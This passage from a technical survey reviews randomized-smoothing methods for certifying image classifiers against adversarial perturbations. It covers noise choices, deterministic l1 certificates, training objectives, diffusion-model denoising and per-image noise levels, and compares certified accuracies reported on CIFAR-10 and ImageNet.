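The largest gain Shu and colleagues report is 6.4 points at radius 3.25, where η = 8 raises certified accuracy from 2.2% to 8.6%. Ordinary Gaussian noise reaches 10.1% at that radius, even though they trained all these networks on the generalized noise with η = 2.

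The order of the rows matches how much the length of the noise varies. By the density formulas, the length varies between draws by about 76% at η = 0.25, 25% at η = 2, 15% at η = 8 and 0.2% for the ordinary Gaussian. The theorem requires the length to vary, but real networks do best when it is almost constant. Shu and colleagues say this conflict arises because real networks don't fully satisfy the concentration assumption. They think the generalized noise is unlikely to overtake the ordinary Gaussian.

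### Probing the boundary with many noises

Double sampling uses one extra noise distribution, but a certificate could use many. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the limits described above come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. A single vote share doesn't show how the boundary between two labels curves near the image, so the ordinary certificate has to assume the worst shape.

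They illustrate this with uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball of fixed radius. Suppose "gibbon" occupies a very thin cone that starts at the image, and "panda" fills the rest of the space. No small perturbation then changes the vote much. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a shifted ball hardly overlaps the original one. The certificate uses no information about f outside the original ball, so its lower bound on the "panda" vote still falls towards zero as the dimension d grows.

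To see how often this matters, Ettedgui and colleagues tested three of Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with noise from two balls of slightly different radius. If the ordinary certificate is the best possible for an image, the correct label's share should fall as the ball expands, but it rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. Some of these increases could be sampling error, because if the two true shares were equal, either estimate would be equally likely to be higher.

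They also prove that a finite number of noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to g's true robustness, so the limits are not absolute. The proof covers the space around the image with a grid and measures f in each cell, which gradually reveals the decision boundary. No one could run this method in its general form, because the number of cells grows exponentially with d. Even two cells per colour value would make 2³⁰⁷² cells for a CIFAR-10 image. Far fewer noise distributions may be enough if something is known in advance about the boundary's shape. The extra measurements never reduce g's accuracy.

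### Smoothing the image in two halves

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, change the smoothed classifier itself. They split each image into two smaller ones, each with two pixels from every 2 × 2 block. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each smaller image, and the system returns the label with the highest total vote.

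If the leading label has vote shares p₁ and p₂ on the two pictures, the certified ℓ2 radius for the whole image is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To force a tie, the attacker needs perturbations of the two pictures whose lengths add up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The two sets of pixels don't overlap, so the total ℓ2 length is smallest when the two perturbations are equally long, which gives the factor of 1/√2. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary vote of 90%.

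The comparison assumes that each network does as well with half of the pixels as one network does with all of them. This assumption fails for a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over the image, because Φ⁻¹ of each vote share falls by a factor of √2, which removes the advantage. A gain is possible only if half of the pixels contain nearly all the information that a network would use. Xia and colleagues rely on neighbouring pixels being similar enough to meet this condition, and report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

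Their claim to mitigate the problem of dimension is weaker. They start from an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that Wu and colleagues proved, which contains a factor of 1/√d, and replace that factor with 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of colour values in the two pictures. When each picture has half of the d values, the new factor is 2.83/√d, which falls at the same rate as 1/√d.

At a fixed σ, neither limit falls as the image grows, because each is multiplied by the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d. The limits stay at about 5σ for ordinary smoothing and 7.1σ when the image is split into two halves. Xia and colleagues plot both limits shrinking, but they set σ = 1/√d, so the noise also shrinks as the image grows. At a fixed σ and fixed vote shares, splitting the image can lengthen the ℓ2 radius by up to 41%, but the ℓ∞ radius still falls as 1/√d.

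## Can ℓ1 certificates do without random sampling?

Unlike ℓ∞ radii, ℓ1 radii need not shrink as images grow. The main remaining drawbacks are the 100,000 noisy copies per image and the small chance that a radius is too large. In 2021 Levine and Feizi removed both by replacing uniform noise with a related kind whose certificate holds even if one random number determines the noise on every colour value. An image then has at most a few thousand possible noisy copies, so a computer can run f on all of them instead of sampling.

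### Splitting noise

For a colour value x between 0 and 1, the method draws a threshold s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If s is below 1, it splits the range in two, and f receives the midpoint of the part that contains x. With s = 0.4, for example, 0.5 and 0.8 both become 0.7, while 0.3 becomes 0.2. This midpoint reveals s and which side of it x is on, but nothing else about x. If s is 1 or more, there is no split, and f receives 0.5 whatever x is.

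Two values x and x′ give f different inputs only if s falls between them, which happens with probability |x − x′|/(2λ). At λ = 1, the values 0.5 and 0.8 give f different inputs in 15% of draws.

In a whole image, every colour value has its own threshold. A perturbation δ changes the picture that f receives only if at least one threshold falls between an old value and the new one. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, Σ|δᵢ|/(2λ) = r/(2λ), where r is the ℓ1 length of δ. In every other draw, f receives the same picture as before and returns the same label. No label's share of the vote can therefore change by more than r/(2λ), and c_A stays ahead of the runner-up if

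r < R = λ(p_A − p_B).

This is the radius for uniform noise, but the proof never assumes that the thresholds are independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. Each threshold has to be uniform by itself, but the thresholds can depend on each other in any way. (For λ below 0.5, Levine and Feizi repeat each threshold at intervals of 2λ, which cuts the range into more parts, and the same bound holds.)

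The certificate for ordinary uniform noise requires the noise to be independent across pixels. In Levine and Feizi's counterexample, both pixels of a two-pixel image receive the same noise, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier checks whether the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The difference is always 0.6 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and always 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4), so the vote falls from 100% to 0%. The ℓ1 distance between the images is 0.4, for which the certificate would allow a change of at most 40 percentage points.

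Adding the same draw of noise to two different images never makes them identical. The guarantee for additive noise therefore depends on overlap, meaning that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other through a different draw. If both pixels of a two-pixel image receive the same noise, the possible noisy copies of each image form a line segment, and the segments for the two images never meet. Splitting noise doesn't need this overlap, because most draws turn both images into the same picture when the perturbation δ is small.

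### A complete list of noisy copies

Levine and Feizi place the thresholds halfway between the 1/255 steps of stored colour values and make 2λ a multiple of 1/255, so each colour value has 255 × 2λ possible thresholds. If the thresholds were independent, there would be (255 × 2λ)^d combinations.

To avoid this, the method draws a fixed offset for each colour value before training and stores the offsets with the classifier. A single number then shifts all the thresholds together, and any threshold that reaches 2λ wraps around to the bottom of the range. Each threshold still takes every possible position equally often, so the proof applies, but there are only 255 × 2λ noisy copies in total, or 3,091 at σ = 3.5, where 2λ = 12.1.

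A toy image shows the whole procedure. It has a left and a right pixel, with grey levels from 0 to 3, and the possible thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The right threshold is always two places ahead of the left one. Suppose f compares the two midpoints and returns the side that looks brighter. For the images (3, 1) and (2, 2), f receives these pictures:

| Copy | Left threshold | Right threshold | Picture from (3, 1) | Label | Picture from (2, 2) | Label |
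|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | (1.75, 1.25) | left | (1.75, 1.25) | left |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | (2.25, 1.5) | left | (2.25, 1.5) | left |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | (2.75, 1.5) | left | (1.25, 1.5) | right |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1.75) | right | (1.5, 1.75) | right |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) | left | (1.5, 2.25) | right |

For the image (3, 1), p_A is exactly 0.8 and p_B is exactly 0.2. On the scale from 0 to 1, λ = 5/6, so R = 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, or one and a half grey levels. Moving one pixel by one level changes exactly one of the five copies, so "left" still wins by at least 3 to 2. The image (2, 2) is two levels away, two of its copies differ from those of (3, 1), and "right" wins. Independent thresholds would require 25 copies instead of five.

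The offsets matter at high noise. If all colour values had the same threshold, the proof would still hold, but f would receive a plain grey picture whenever that threshold exceeded 1. At σ = 3.5 this would happen in 92% of copies, so f's label for plain grey would win the vote for every image. With different offsets, about 8% of the colour values in each copy carry information and the rest are grey.

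The degenerate case also shows that the certificate can be too cautious, because the formula gives a finite radius even to a classifier that never changes its answer. Levine and Feizi prove that r/(2λ) is the smallest limit on the change in the vote that holds for every f, but also that the vote sometimes guarantees a larger radius than R.

Every share of the vote is exact, so the certificate has no failure probability and g never abstains. A fixed order of the labels decides ties. The certificate covers only images whose values lie on the 255-step scale, but a system can reject any others. One disadvantage is the lack of a quick way to get a label without a certificate. PREDICT can use as few as 100 noisy copies, while the deterministic classifier has to run all 441 at σ = 0.5 and all 3,091 at σ = 3.5.

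A complete list also avoids sampling's problem with rounding. The theorems for added noise assume that the noise can take any real value, but computers round their results. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show how this can lead to false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected method for quantized inputs is about as fast as ordinary sampling and assumes only a source of fair random bits. Its certificates are very similar to the usual ones for the classifiers tested so far, so rounding appears to have little practical effect on results that don't deliberately exploit it.

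### Results against uniform noise

Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform-noise experiments of Yang and colleagues and trained networks on splitting noise in the same way. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the best certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Uniform with stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
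| Deterministic splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Deterministic splitting with stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

With whichever training suits each noise better, the deterministic method leads by one point at radius 0.5 and nine points at radius 4. Without stability training, it leads by up to 17 points. Two further sets of random offsets changed the best accuracies by at most 0.65 points.

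The deterministic networks without stability training needed 662 runs per image for the result at radius 0.5, 1,104 at radius 1, 2,650 at radius 2 and 3,091 at radii 3 and 4. At σ = 3.5, deterministic certification took 0.41 seconds per image, while certification with 100,000 uniform samples took 13.44 seconds on the same type of graphics card.

On 500 ImageNet images, Levine and Feizi tested noise levels of 0.5, 2 and 3.5, which require 441, 1,766 and 3,091 runs. The deterministic method did better than uniform noise at all three, with and without stability training. But stability training seemed to reduce its accuracy on clean images at high noise.

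Higher ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10 have appeared since then. Lin and colleagues report 76.1% at radius 3 with Laplace noise, and UCAN reports 46% at radius 4, but neither method gives a valid certificate for a deployed system. Among ordinary certificates, the uniform-noise networks that Yang and colleagues pre-trained on extra images reach 74% at radius 0.5, but the deterministic method beats them from radius 1 upwards without extra data.

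### Exact votes or easier pictures?

The improvement could come from the exact votes or from the different noise. To separate the two, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds and ordinary sampling. At σ = 0.15, all three methods performed about equally on CIFAR-10. At medium noise levels, the two sampled methods (uniform noise and independent splitting noise) performed similarly, and the deterministic method did better. At high noise, the largest gap was between the two sampled methods, so most of the gain there came from the change in noise.

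Levine and Feizi attribute the gain at medium noise to the removal of estimation error. The confidence bound can explain only a small part of this gain, because 100,000 noisy copies already give nearly the exact radius under uniform noise. The use of p_B probably matters more. Ordinary sampling replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, whereas the deterministic method computes every label's share exactly. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, using p_B increases the radius from 0.2λ to 0.5λ. A sampled certificate could recover much of that increase by estimating p_B as well. The deterministic networks may also benefit from being trained and used on the same few thousand threshold patterns, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

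At high noise, the advantage comes from presenting the same information in a form that is easier for f to learn from. With uniform noise at σ = 3.5, a noisy value has a 92% chance of landing between −5.06 and 6.06, whatever the original value was. Every value in that range is equally likely for every original, so it gives no information about the original, and f has to learn to ignore the whole range. Splitting noise replaces all of these values with 0.5. At σ = 3.5 and without stability training, clean accuracy was 53.4% with uniform noise and 65.4% with the deterministic method.

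A fixed rule converts one noise into the other when λ is at least 0.5. It changes a noisy value z to

- (z + λ)/2 if z is below 1 − λ;
- 0.5 if z is between 1 − λ and λ;
- (z − λ + 1)/2 if z is above λ.

Applying this rule to independent uniform noise gives exactly independent splitting noise, so the rule could serve as the first layer of f and the ordinary uniform certificate would still apply. The 2020 accuracies therefore understate what uniform noise can certify at high σ.

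Levine and Feizi tried to close the gap by placing a trained denoising network in front of the classifier, but the gap persisted at σ = 2 and above with all three training methods they used. They suggest that uniform noise is also harder for the denoiser to learn.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles (2022)* reports a related effect in decision stumps, which are much simpler classifiers that compare one input value with one threshold. Under uniform noise, training often placed the thresholds outside the range from 0 to 1, even though every original value was inside it. This fits Levine and Feizi's analysis, because once λ exceeds 1, all the informative noisy values lie outside that range.

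Laplace noise has a similar redundancy. All noisy values above 1 give the same information about the original value, however large they are, and so do all those below 0. Clipping the noisy copies to the range from 0 to 1 would therefore lose no information and might make them easier to classify. A fair comparison at high noise would give the networks trained with uniform noise and those trained with Laplace noise a first layer suited to their noise.

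### Using the limits on pixel values

*Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, also by Voráček and Hein, enlarges ℓ1 certificates by excluding attacks that push a colour value below 0 or above 1. Under independent uniform noise, the gain increases with the noise level.

If no value can change by more than 1, a total change of 5 must be spread over at least five values. At σ = 3.5, the old and new cubes then overlap by at least 65%, compared with 59% if one value could change by 5.

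The worst case within the limits is an image with enough values at 0 or 1 for the attacker to make full changes. Even then, the radii at σ = 3.5 increase as follows:

| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uniform radius | 1.21 | 3.03 | 4.85 | 6.06 |
| Radius with values kept between 0 and 1 | 1.23 | 3.35 | 5.94 | 8.05 |

The uniform radius is therefore limited to λ partly because it covers attacks that no valid image could contain. The gain is slightly larger for images with mid-range values. If every value starts at 0.5, none can move by more than 0.5, and the radius for p_A = 0.9 is 6.07.

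This calculation requires independent noise, so it doesn't enlarge the deterministic certificate. With shared offsets at σ = 3.5, changing one colour value from 0 to 1 alters 255 of the 3,091 copies. If an attacker finds six values that alter non-overlapping sets of copies, changing all six alters 1,530, almost enough to tie a unanimous vote. A defender who wants an ℓ1 certificate therefore has to choose between exact votes and a sampled certificate up to a third larger for the same p_A at this noise level.

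### Why Gaussian noise still needs sampling

The splitting proof works for ℓ1 because it adds up one probability for each colour value, and each is proportional to |δᵢ|. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.55 but an ℓ1 length of 31. At σ = 3.5 the probabilities then add up to 2.5, which gives no limit because it is above 1. The Gaussian proof covers such a change because independent noise on the colour values has the same spread in every direction. Sharing noise between the values, as in the two-pixel counterexample, can leave some directions without noise.

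Calculating the Gaussian vote exactly would require integrating f over all of image space. Brau and colleagues note that the smoothed version of a black-box model has no closed form. Levine and Feizi describe a deterministic ℓ2 method by Kao and colleagues whose running time grows exponentially with the input dimension. To make it practical, Kao and colleagues limit how fast the output of the network's first layers can change with the input, and smooth only that low-dimensional output. They consider the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

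For some simple classifiers, the votes under Gaussian noise can be calculated exactly. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* does this for ensembles of decision stumps, under both Gaussian and uniform noise. Each stump uses only one input value, so the calculation can handle the values one at a time instead of covering every combination. This doesn't work for a deep network, whose layers mix all the values. Levine and Feizi leave open whether some other non-additive noise could do for ℓ2 what splitting noise does for ℓ1.

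## How much depends on training, denoising and noise scale?

Every radius formula calculates the radius from the vote, which depends on how well f labels noisy images. A network trained only on clean images gets almost no certificate because, as Lin and colleagues point out, its labels can change a great deal under noise.

Noise augmentation lowers the average of −log F_y over noisy copies of the training images, where F_y is the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct label. This loss treats each copy separately, whereas g depends on all of them together. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument about denoised images that also explains why ordinary noise augmentation works. Suppose two noisy copies of the panda get scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.40, while the loss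 of their average score, 0.7, is 0.36. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average score never exceeds the average loss, so lowering the average loss also limits the loss of the average score, which is a smooth substitute for the vote.

Smoothed classifiers are less accurate on clean images. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.25 labelled 75% correctly, while an ordinary network of a similar kind reaches about 95%. Lin and colleagues add that a method that needs special training can't certify a network somebody else has already trained.

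### Training for a larger radius

To certify a radius of 1 at σ = 0.5, the top class must receive 97.7% of the vote. Training with noise augmentation doesn't target a particular radius, but several later methods try to do so directly.

Salman and colleagues trained f adversarially, using their attack on the averaged vote. At each step they searched for the perturbation in an ℓ2 ball that most reduced the correct label's average score, then trained f on noisy copies of the attacked image.

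MACER, which Runtian Zhai and colleagues published in 2020, trains f without adversarial attacks. It replaces the vote shares in the radius formula with average scores, because vote shares change in jumps and provide no usable gradient. It then adjusts f to increase the resulting radius.

Consistency regularization, also from 2020, adds a penalty to the noise-augmentation loss. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use it in this form:

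w₁ × (average of KL(F̄(x) ‖ F(x + ε))) + w₂ × H(F̄(x)),

where F(x + ε) is the list of scores for one noisy copy, F̄(x) is the average list, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two lists of probabilities differ, so the first term is zero if every noisy copy gets the same scores. A network could achieve that by giving all labels equal scores for every image. The second term, the entropy H, is largest for equal scores and so discourages this. In practice two noisy copies per image are enough, which makes the method cheap.

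Stability training is similar but compares each noisy copy with the clean image instead of with the average.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, collected the published ℓ2 results. On CIFAR-10, with the best of three noise levels at each radius, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

| Training of f | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
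| Noise augmentation | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial training of g | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| MACER | 71.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Consistency regularization | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |

Although the three newer objectives look quite different, their certified accuracies at radius 1 are within half a point of each other and 16 points above that of noise augmentation. Gaps this small can't rank the three, since the figures come from separate papers. Their clean accuracies differ more. The classifiers behind the last column label 66% of clean images correctly with noise augmentation and with MACER, 57% with adversarial training and 52% with consistency regularization.

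### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing places a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. The denoiser reduces the noise in each noisy copy of the image, and the classifier labels the result. Together, the two networks form the base classifier f. The theorem holds for any f, so the certificate needs no new proof, even though an attacker may fool the denoiser too.

Hadi Salman and a different group of colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 and trained their own denoisers. Their classifier was strong but the denoiser was not, and on ImageNet they certified 33% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network.

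Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a diffusion model. These models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. Their training data are pictures of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · (Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1),

where a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network learns to predict the clean picture at every step. Smoothing adds noise to the image without shrinking it, so one has to find the step with the same ratio of noise to picture:

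σ² = (1 − a)/a.

Diffusion models usually store colour values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and the matching step has a = 1/2. The procedure multiplies the noisy copy by √a = 0.71, runs the diffusion model once at that step, and passes its prediction to an ordinary classifier, with no additional training.

Running the diffusion model once can preserve the original picture better than refining it over hundreds of steps. Each step of the usual process adds a little fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model then generates details to replace it. Carlini and colleagues show examples in which one run gives a blurry but faithful picture, while the full process gives a sharp picture of something else. A deterministic sampler avoids this problem by adding no noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised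 images from 36% to 54%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy.

The advantage of diffusion models over earlier denoisers seems to come from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images correctly. At σ = 0.5, a model trained only at that level gave 60%, one trained at three levels gave 68%, and one trained on the full range gave 72%. A model trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 16%.

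### What diffusion denoising achieves

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They certified 1,000 random test images with 10,000 noisy copies each:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
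| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At radius 0.5, the denoising method certifies 71% of images, 14 points more than the best earlier figure of 57%. At radius 3, it does worse than the best specially trained networks, which certify 23%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise even a single denoising run produces features of the wrong class.

The smaller number of copies probably contributes too. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 3 from 10,000 copies allows at most three wrong votes, or 0.03%. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, up to about 0.1% of the votes can be wrong.

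On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller. Carlini and colleagues certified the whole test set using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. An off-the-shelf classifier reached 76.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 63.0% at 0.5, but only 32.1% at radius 1, below all three of the training methods above. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 79.3%, 65.5% and 35.5%. At the reported speed of 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 processor, each certificate takes about two minutes, so certifying the test set at one noise level would take one processor about two weeks.

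### Correcting the denoiser's mistakes

If ε is the noise that smoothing added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised picture is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives the clean image plus σ times the estimation error. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift, meaning the classifier's inputs differ from its training data. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

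Fine-tuning on denoised images, as Carlini and colleagues did, exposes the classifier to typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for harmful ones. They draw random noise, change it by one small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee doesn't change. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, they report these certified accuracies on ImageNet:

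| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

These are the highest ImageNet figures among the methods described here, but the test had only 100 images, so a gain from 68% to 74% is six images. Each figure has a standard error of three to five points, so the 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on ten times as many images with a larger classifier. At radius 1.5, the lead over their 38.1% is too large to be due to chance. Fine-tuning on random noise accounts for about half of the improvement over the off-the-shelf classifier.

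On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the same method certified 69.6% at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified a higher percentage at radii 0.25 and 0.5. At radius 1, the method's result is about four points above the 42.8% that Hedayatnia and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on random noise.

Different papers can report different figures for the same system. Sun and colleagues reran the off-the-shelf CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies and certified 57.0% at radius 0.5, where Carlini and colleagues had reported 63.0%. The smaller sample explains little of the gap at that radius, so differences of a few points between papers deserve some suspicion.

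### Denoising in several steps

*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing around each denoised image. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) replaces the separate classifier with the diffusion model itself, extended to classify noisy images.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and builds up a picture in 20 steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean picture, and the method moves this prediction part of the way towards the actual image and then adds fresh Gaussian noise. Information about the image therefore enters in small, noisy portions, and later steps can depend on what earlier ones produced.

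The proof has to limit the total information revealed about the image. Two looks at an image with independent noise of standard deviation 1.41 reveal as much as one look with standard deviation 1, because averaging the two reduces the noise to that level. In general, the values of 1/σᵢ² for the separate steps add up, and the method stops using the image once the sum reaches 1/σ². A result from differential privacy shows that this rule works even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and the radius formula stays the same.

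Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet images, and report how many they could certify at radius 0, which means that the lower bound on the correct label's share exceeded one half:

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising run | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Several steps without adaptation, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive steps, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

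Each of the five votes comes from a separate run of the random part of the denoising, which uses no further information about the image. At σ = 1.5, the adaptive method certifies 21 more images than a single run, but only three more than the version without adaptation. Most of the gain therefore comes from denoising in several steps and voting. There are no results for positive radii.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds extra noise inside the network and limits how much each layer can amplify a change. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1, both below diffusion denoising. The certificate assumes that the whole network at most doubles the distance between two inputs. The paper derives this limit for a single block, but two such blocks in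 a row could quadruple the distance.

### Better networks or better noise?

For ℓ2, training and denoising matter far more than the shape of the noise. Shu and colleagues found differences of at most 0.7 points between the ordinary Gaussian and closely related distributions. Over the same range of radii, better training and denoising raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to over 70% at radius 0.5, and from 37% to 54% or more at radius 1.

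For ℓ1, the choice of noise has an effect comparable to that of training and denoising. Replacing Laplace with uniform noise, with the same training, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 7 to 16 points. But a Gaussian certificate has the same radius in ℓ1 as in ℓ2, so all the Gaussian results above also apply to ℓ1. Diffusion denoising with Gaussian noise certifies 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, while Yang and colleagues' best uniform-noise network, with stability training, certified 60%. At radius 1 the figures are 54% for Gaussian and 55% for uniform noise, and at radius 2 they are 30% and 48%. Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuned system extends the Gaussian lead to a radius of about 1.5, but was tested on only 100 images.

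This does not show that Gaussian noise is better for small ℓ1 radii, because the models differ greatly in size. The denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues together have 857 million parameters, while the ResNet-50 used by Yang and colleagues has about 25 million. On CIFAR-10, deterministic splitting noise still certifies 63% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with at most 47% for the Gaussian systems here.

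A fair test would give uniform and Laplace noise denoisers as good as those available for Gaussian noise, but no one appears to have published a diffusion denoiser for smoothing with either. Levine and Feizi did train ordinary denoisers for uniform noise. The theory allows a denoiser for any of the three noises, since the denoiser is just part of f. But Gaussian noise is the standard choice for image generation, so Gaussian smoothing can reuse powerful existing denoisers, while the other two would need large models trained specially for them.

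One could also try an existing diffusion model on uniform noise and count the votes. It might do reasonably well, because sums over many pixels look nearly normal whatever the noise. But these models are sensitive to the wrong noise level, as the drop to 16% shows, and they may also be sensitive to the wrong type of noise.

### One noise level for every image

Better denoisers have not removed the need to choose σ. No single σ is best at every radius in the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, or in those of Cohen and colleagues.

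The best σ also varies from image to image. Sun and colleagues give the example of one image with a certified radius of 1.6 at σ = 0.5 but no certificate at 0.25 or 1, and another with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Data-dependent smoothing, which chooses σ separately for each image, may therefore seem a simple way to improve certification.

The usual proof does not allow it. Suppose a system chooses σ = 0.25 for the panda photograph, and f labels 95% of the noisy copies "panda". The formula gives a radius of 0.41. An attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.1, which makes the system choose σ = 1 for the new image, and at that noise level f returns "gibbon". The theorem is still correct, because "panda" would have won at σ = 0.25, but the system no longer uses σ = 0.25. (UCAN's noise for individual images has the same flaw.)

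Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Súkeník and colleagues that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma can cover two different values of σ only if the difference is very small. This is because ImageNet images have so many dimensions that the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies at a given σ. Noisy copies at σ = 0.50 and σ = 0.51 therefore lie on two thin shells with almost no overlap, and we can infer almost nothing about the votes on one shell from the votes on the other.

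Two earlier methods avoid the problem by storing results. After certifying an image, the system records the certified region and its σ, and any later image inside that region gets the same σ. The answer for an image can then depend on which images came before it, and the system can't process images in parallel.

Jeong and Shin (2023) use a cascade of fixed noise levels in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. The system starts with the largest σ and accepts the top label if its share of the vote is high enough. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller σ. A certificate has to guarantee that the final label keeps winning and that no earlier level starts to return a different one. Suppose a label needs a majority to be accepted. At σ = 1 no label has one, and "gibbon" has 30%. At σ = 0.5 the system accepts "panda" with 90%. "Panda" is guaranteed to keep its majority up to a distance of 0.64,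 but "gibbon" could reach a majority at σ = 1 at a distance of 0.52, so the certified radius is 0.52.

A confident mistake at high noise ends the cascade too early. Jeong and Shin therefore also fine-tune the diffusion model to denoise consistently when the original image is recoverable and to produce varied images when it isn't, so that the votes are split and the cascade continues. In one of their experiments, the combination raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

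### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual Randomized Smoothing, by Sun and colleagues, lets a network choose σ and then certifies the choice. (Xia and colleagues' method of splitting the image in two has a similar name but is unrelated.) If the chosen σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ of the image, then inside that ball the system is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ. The ordinary radius R_c therefore applies there, and the answer is safe up to

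R = min(R_σ, R_c).

Sun and colleagues obtain R_σ by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem whose labels are the permitted noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They smooth this classifier, the variance estimator, with Gaussian noise of a fixed σ = 1 and run CERTIFY on it. In the panda example, if the estimator assigns σ = 0.25 to 80% of the noisy copies, R_σ is 0.84. The perturbation of length 0.1 can no longer change σ, and the final radius remains 0.41. If the estimator assigns σ = 0.25 to only 60% of the copies, R_σ and the final radius are both 0.25.

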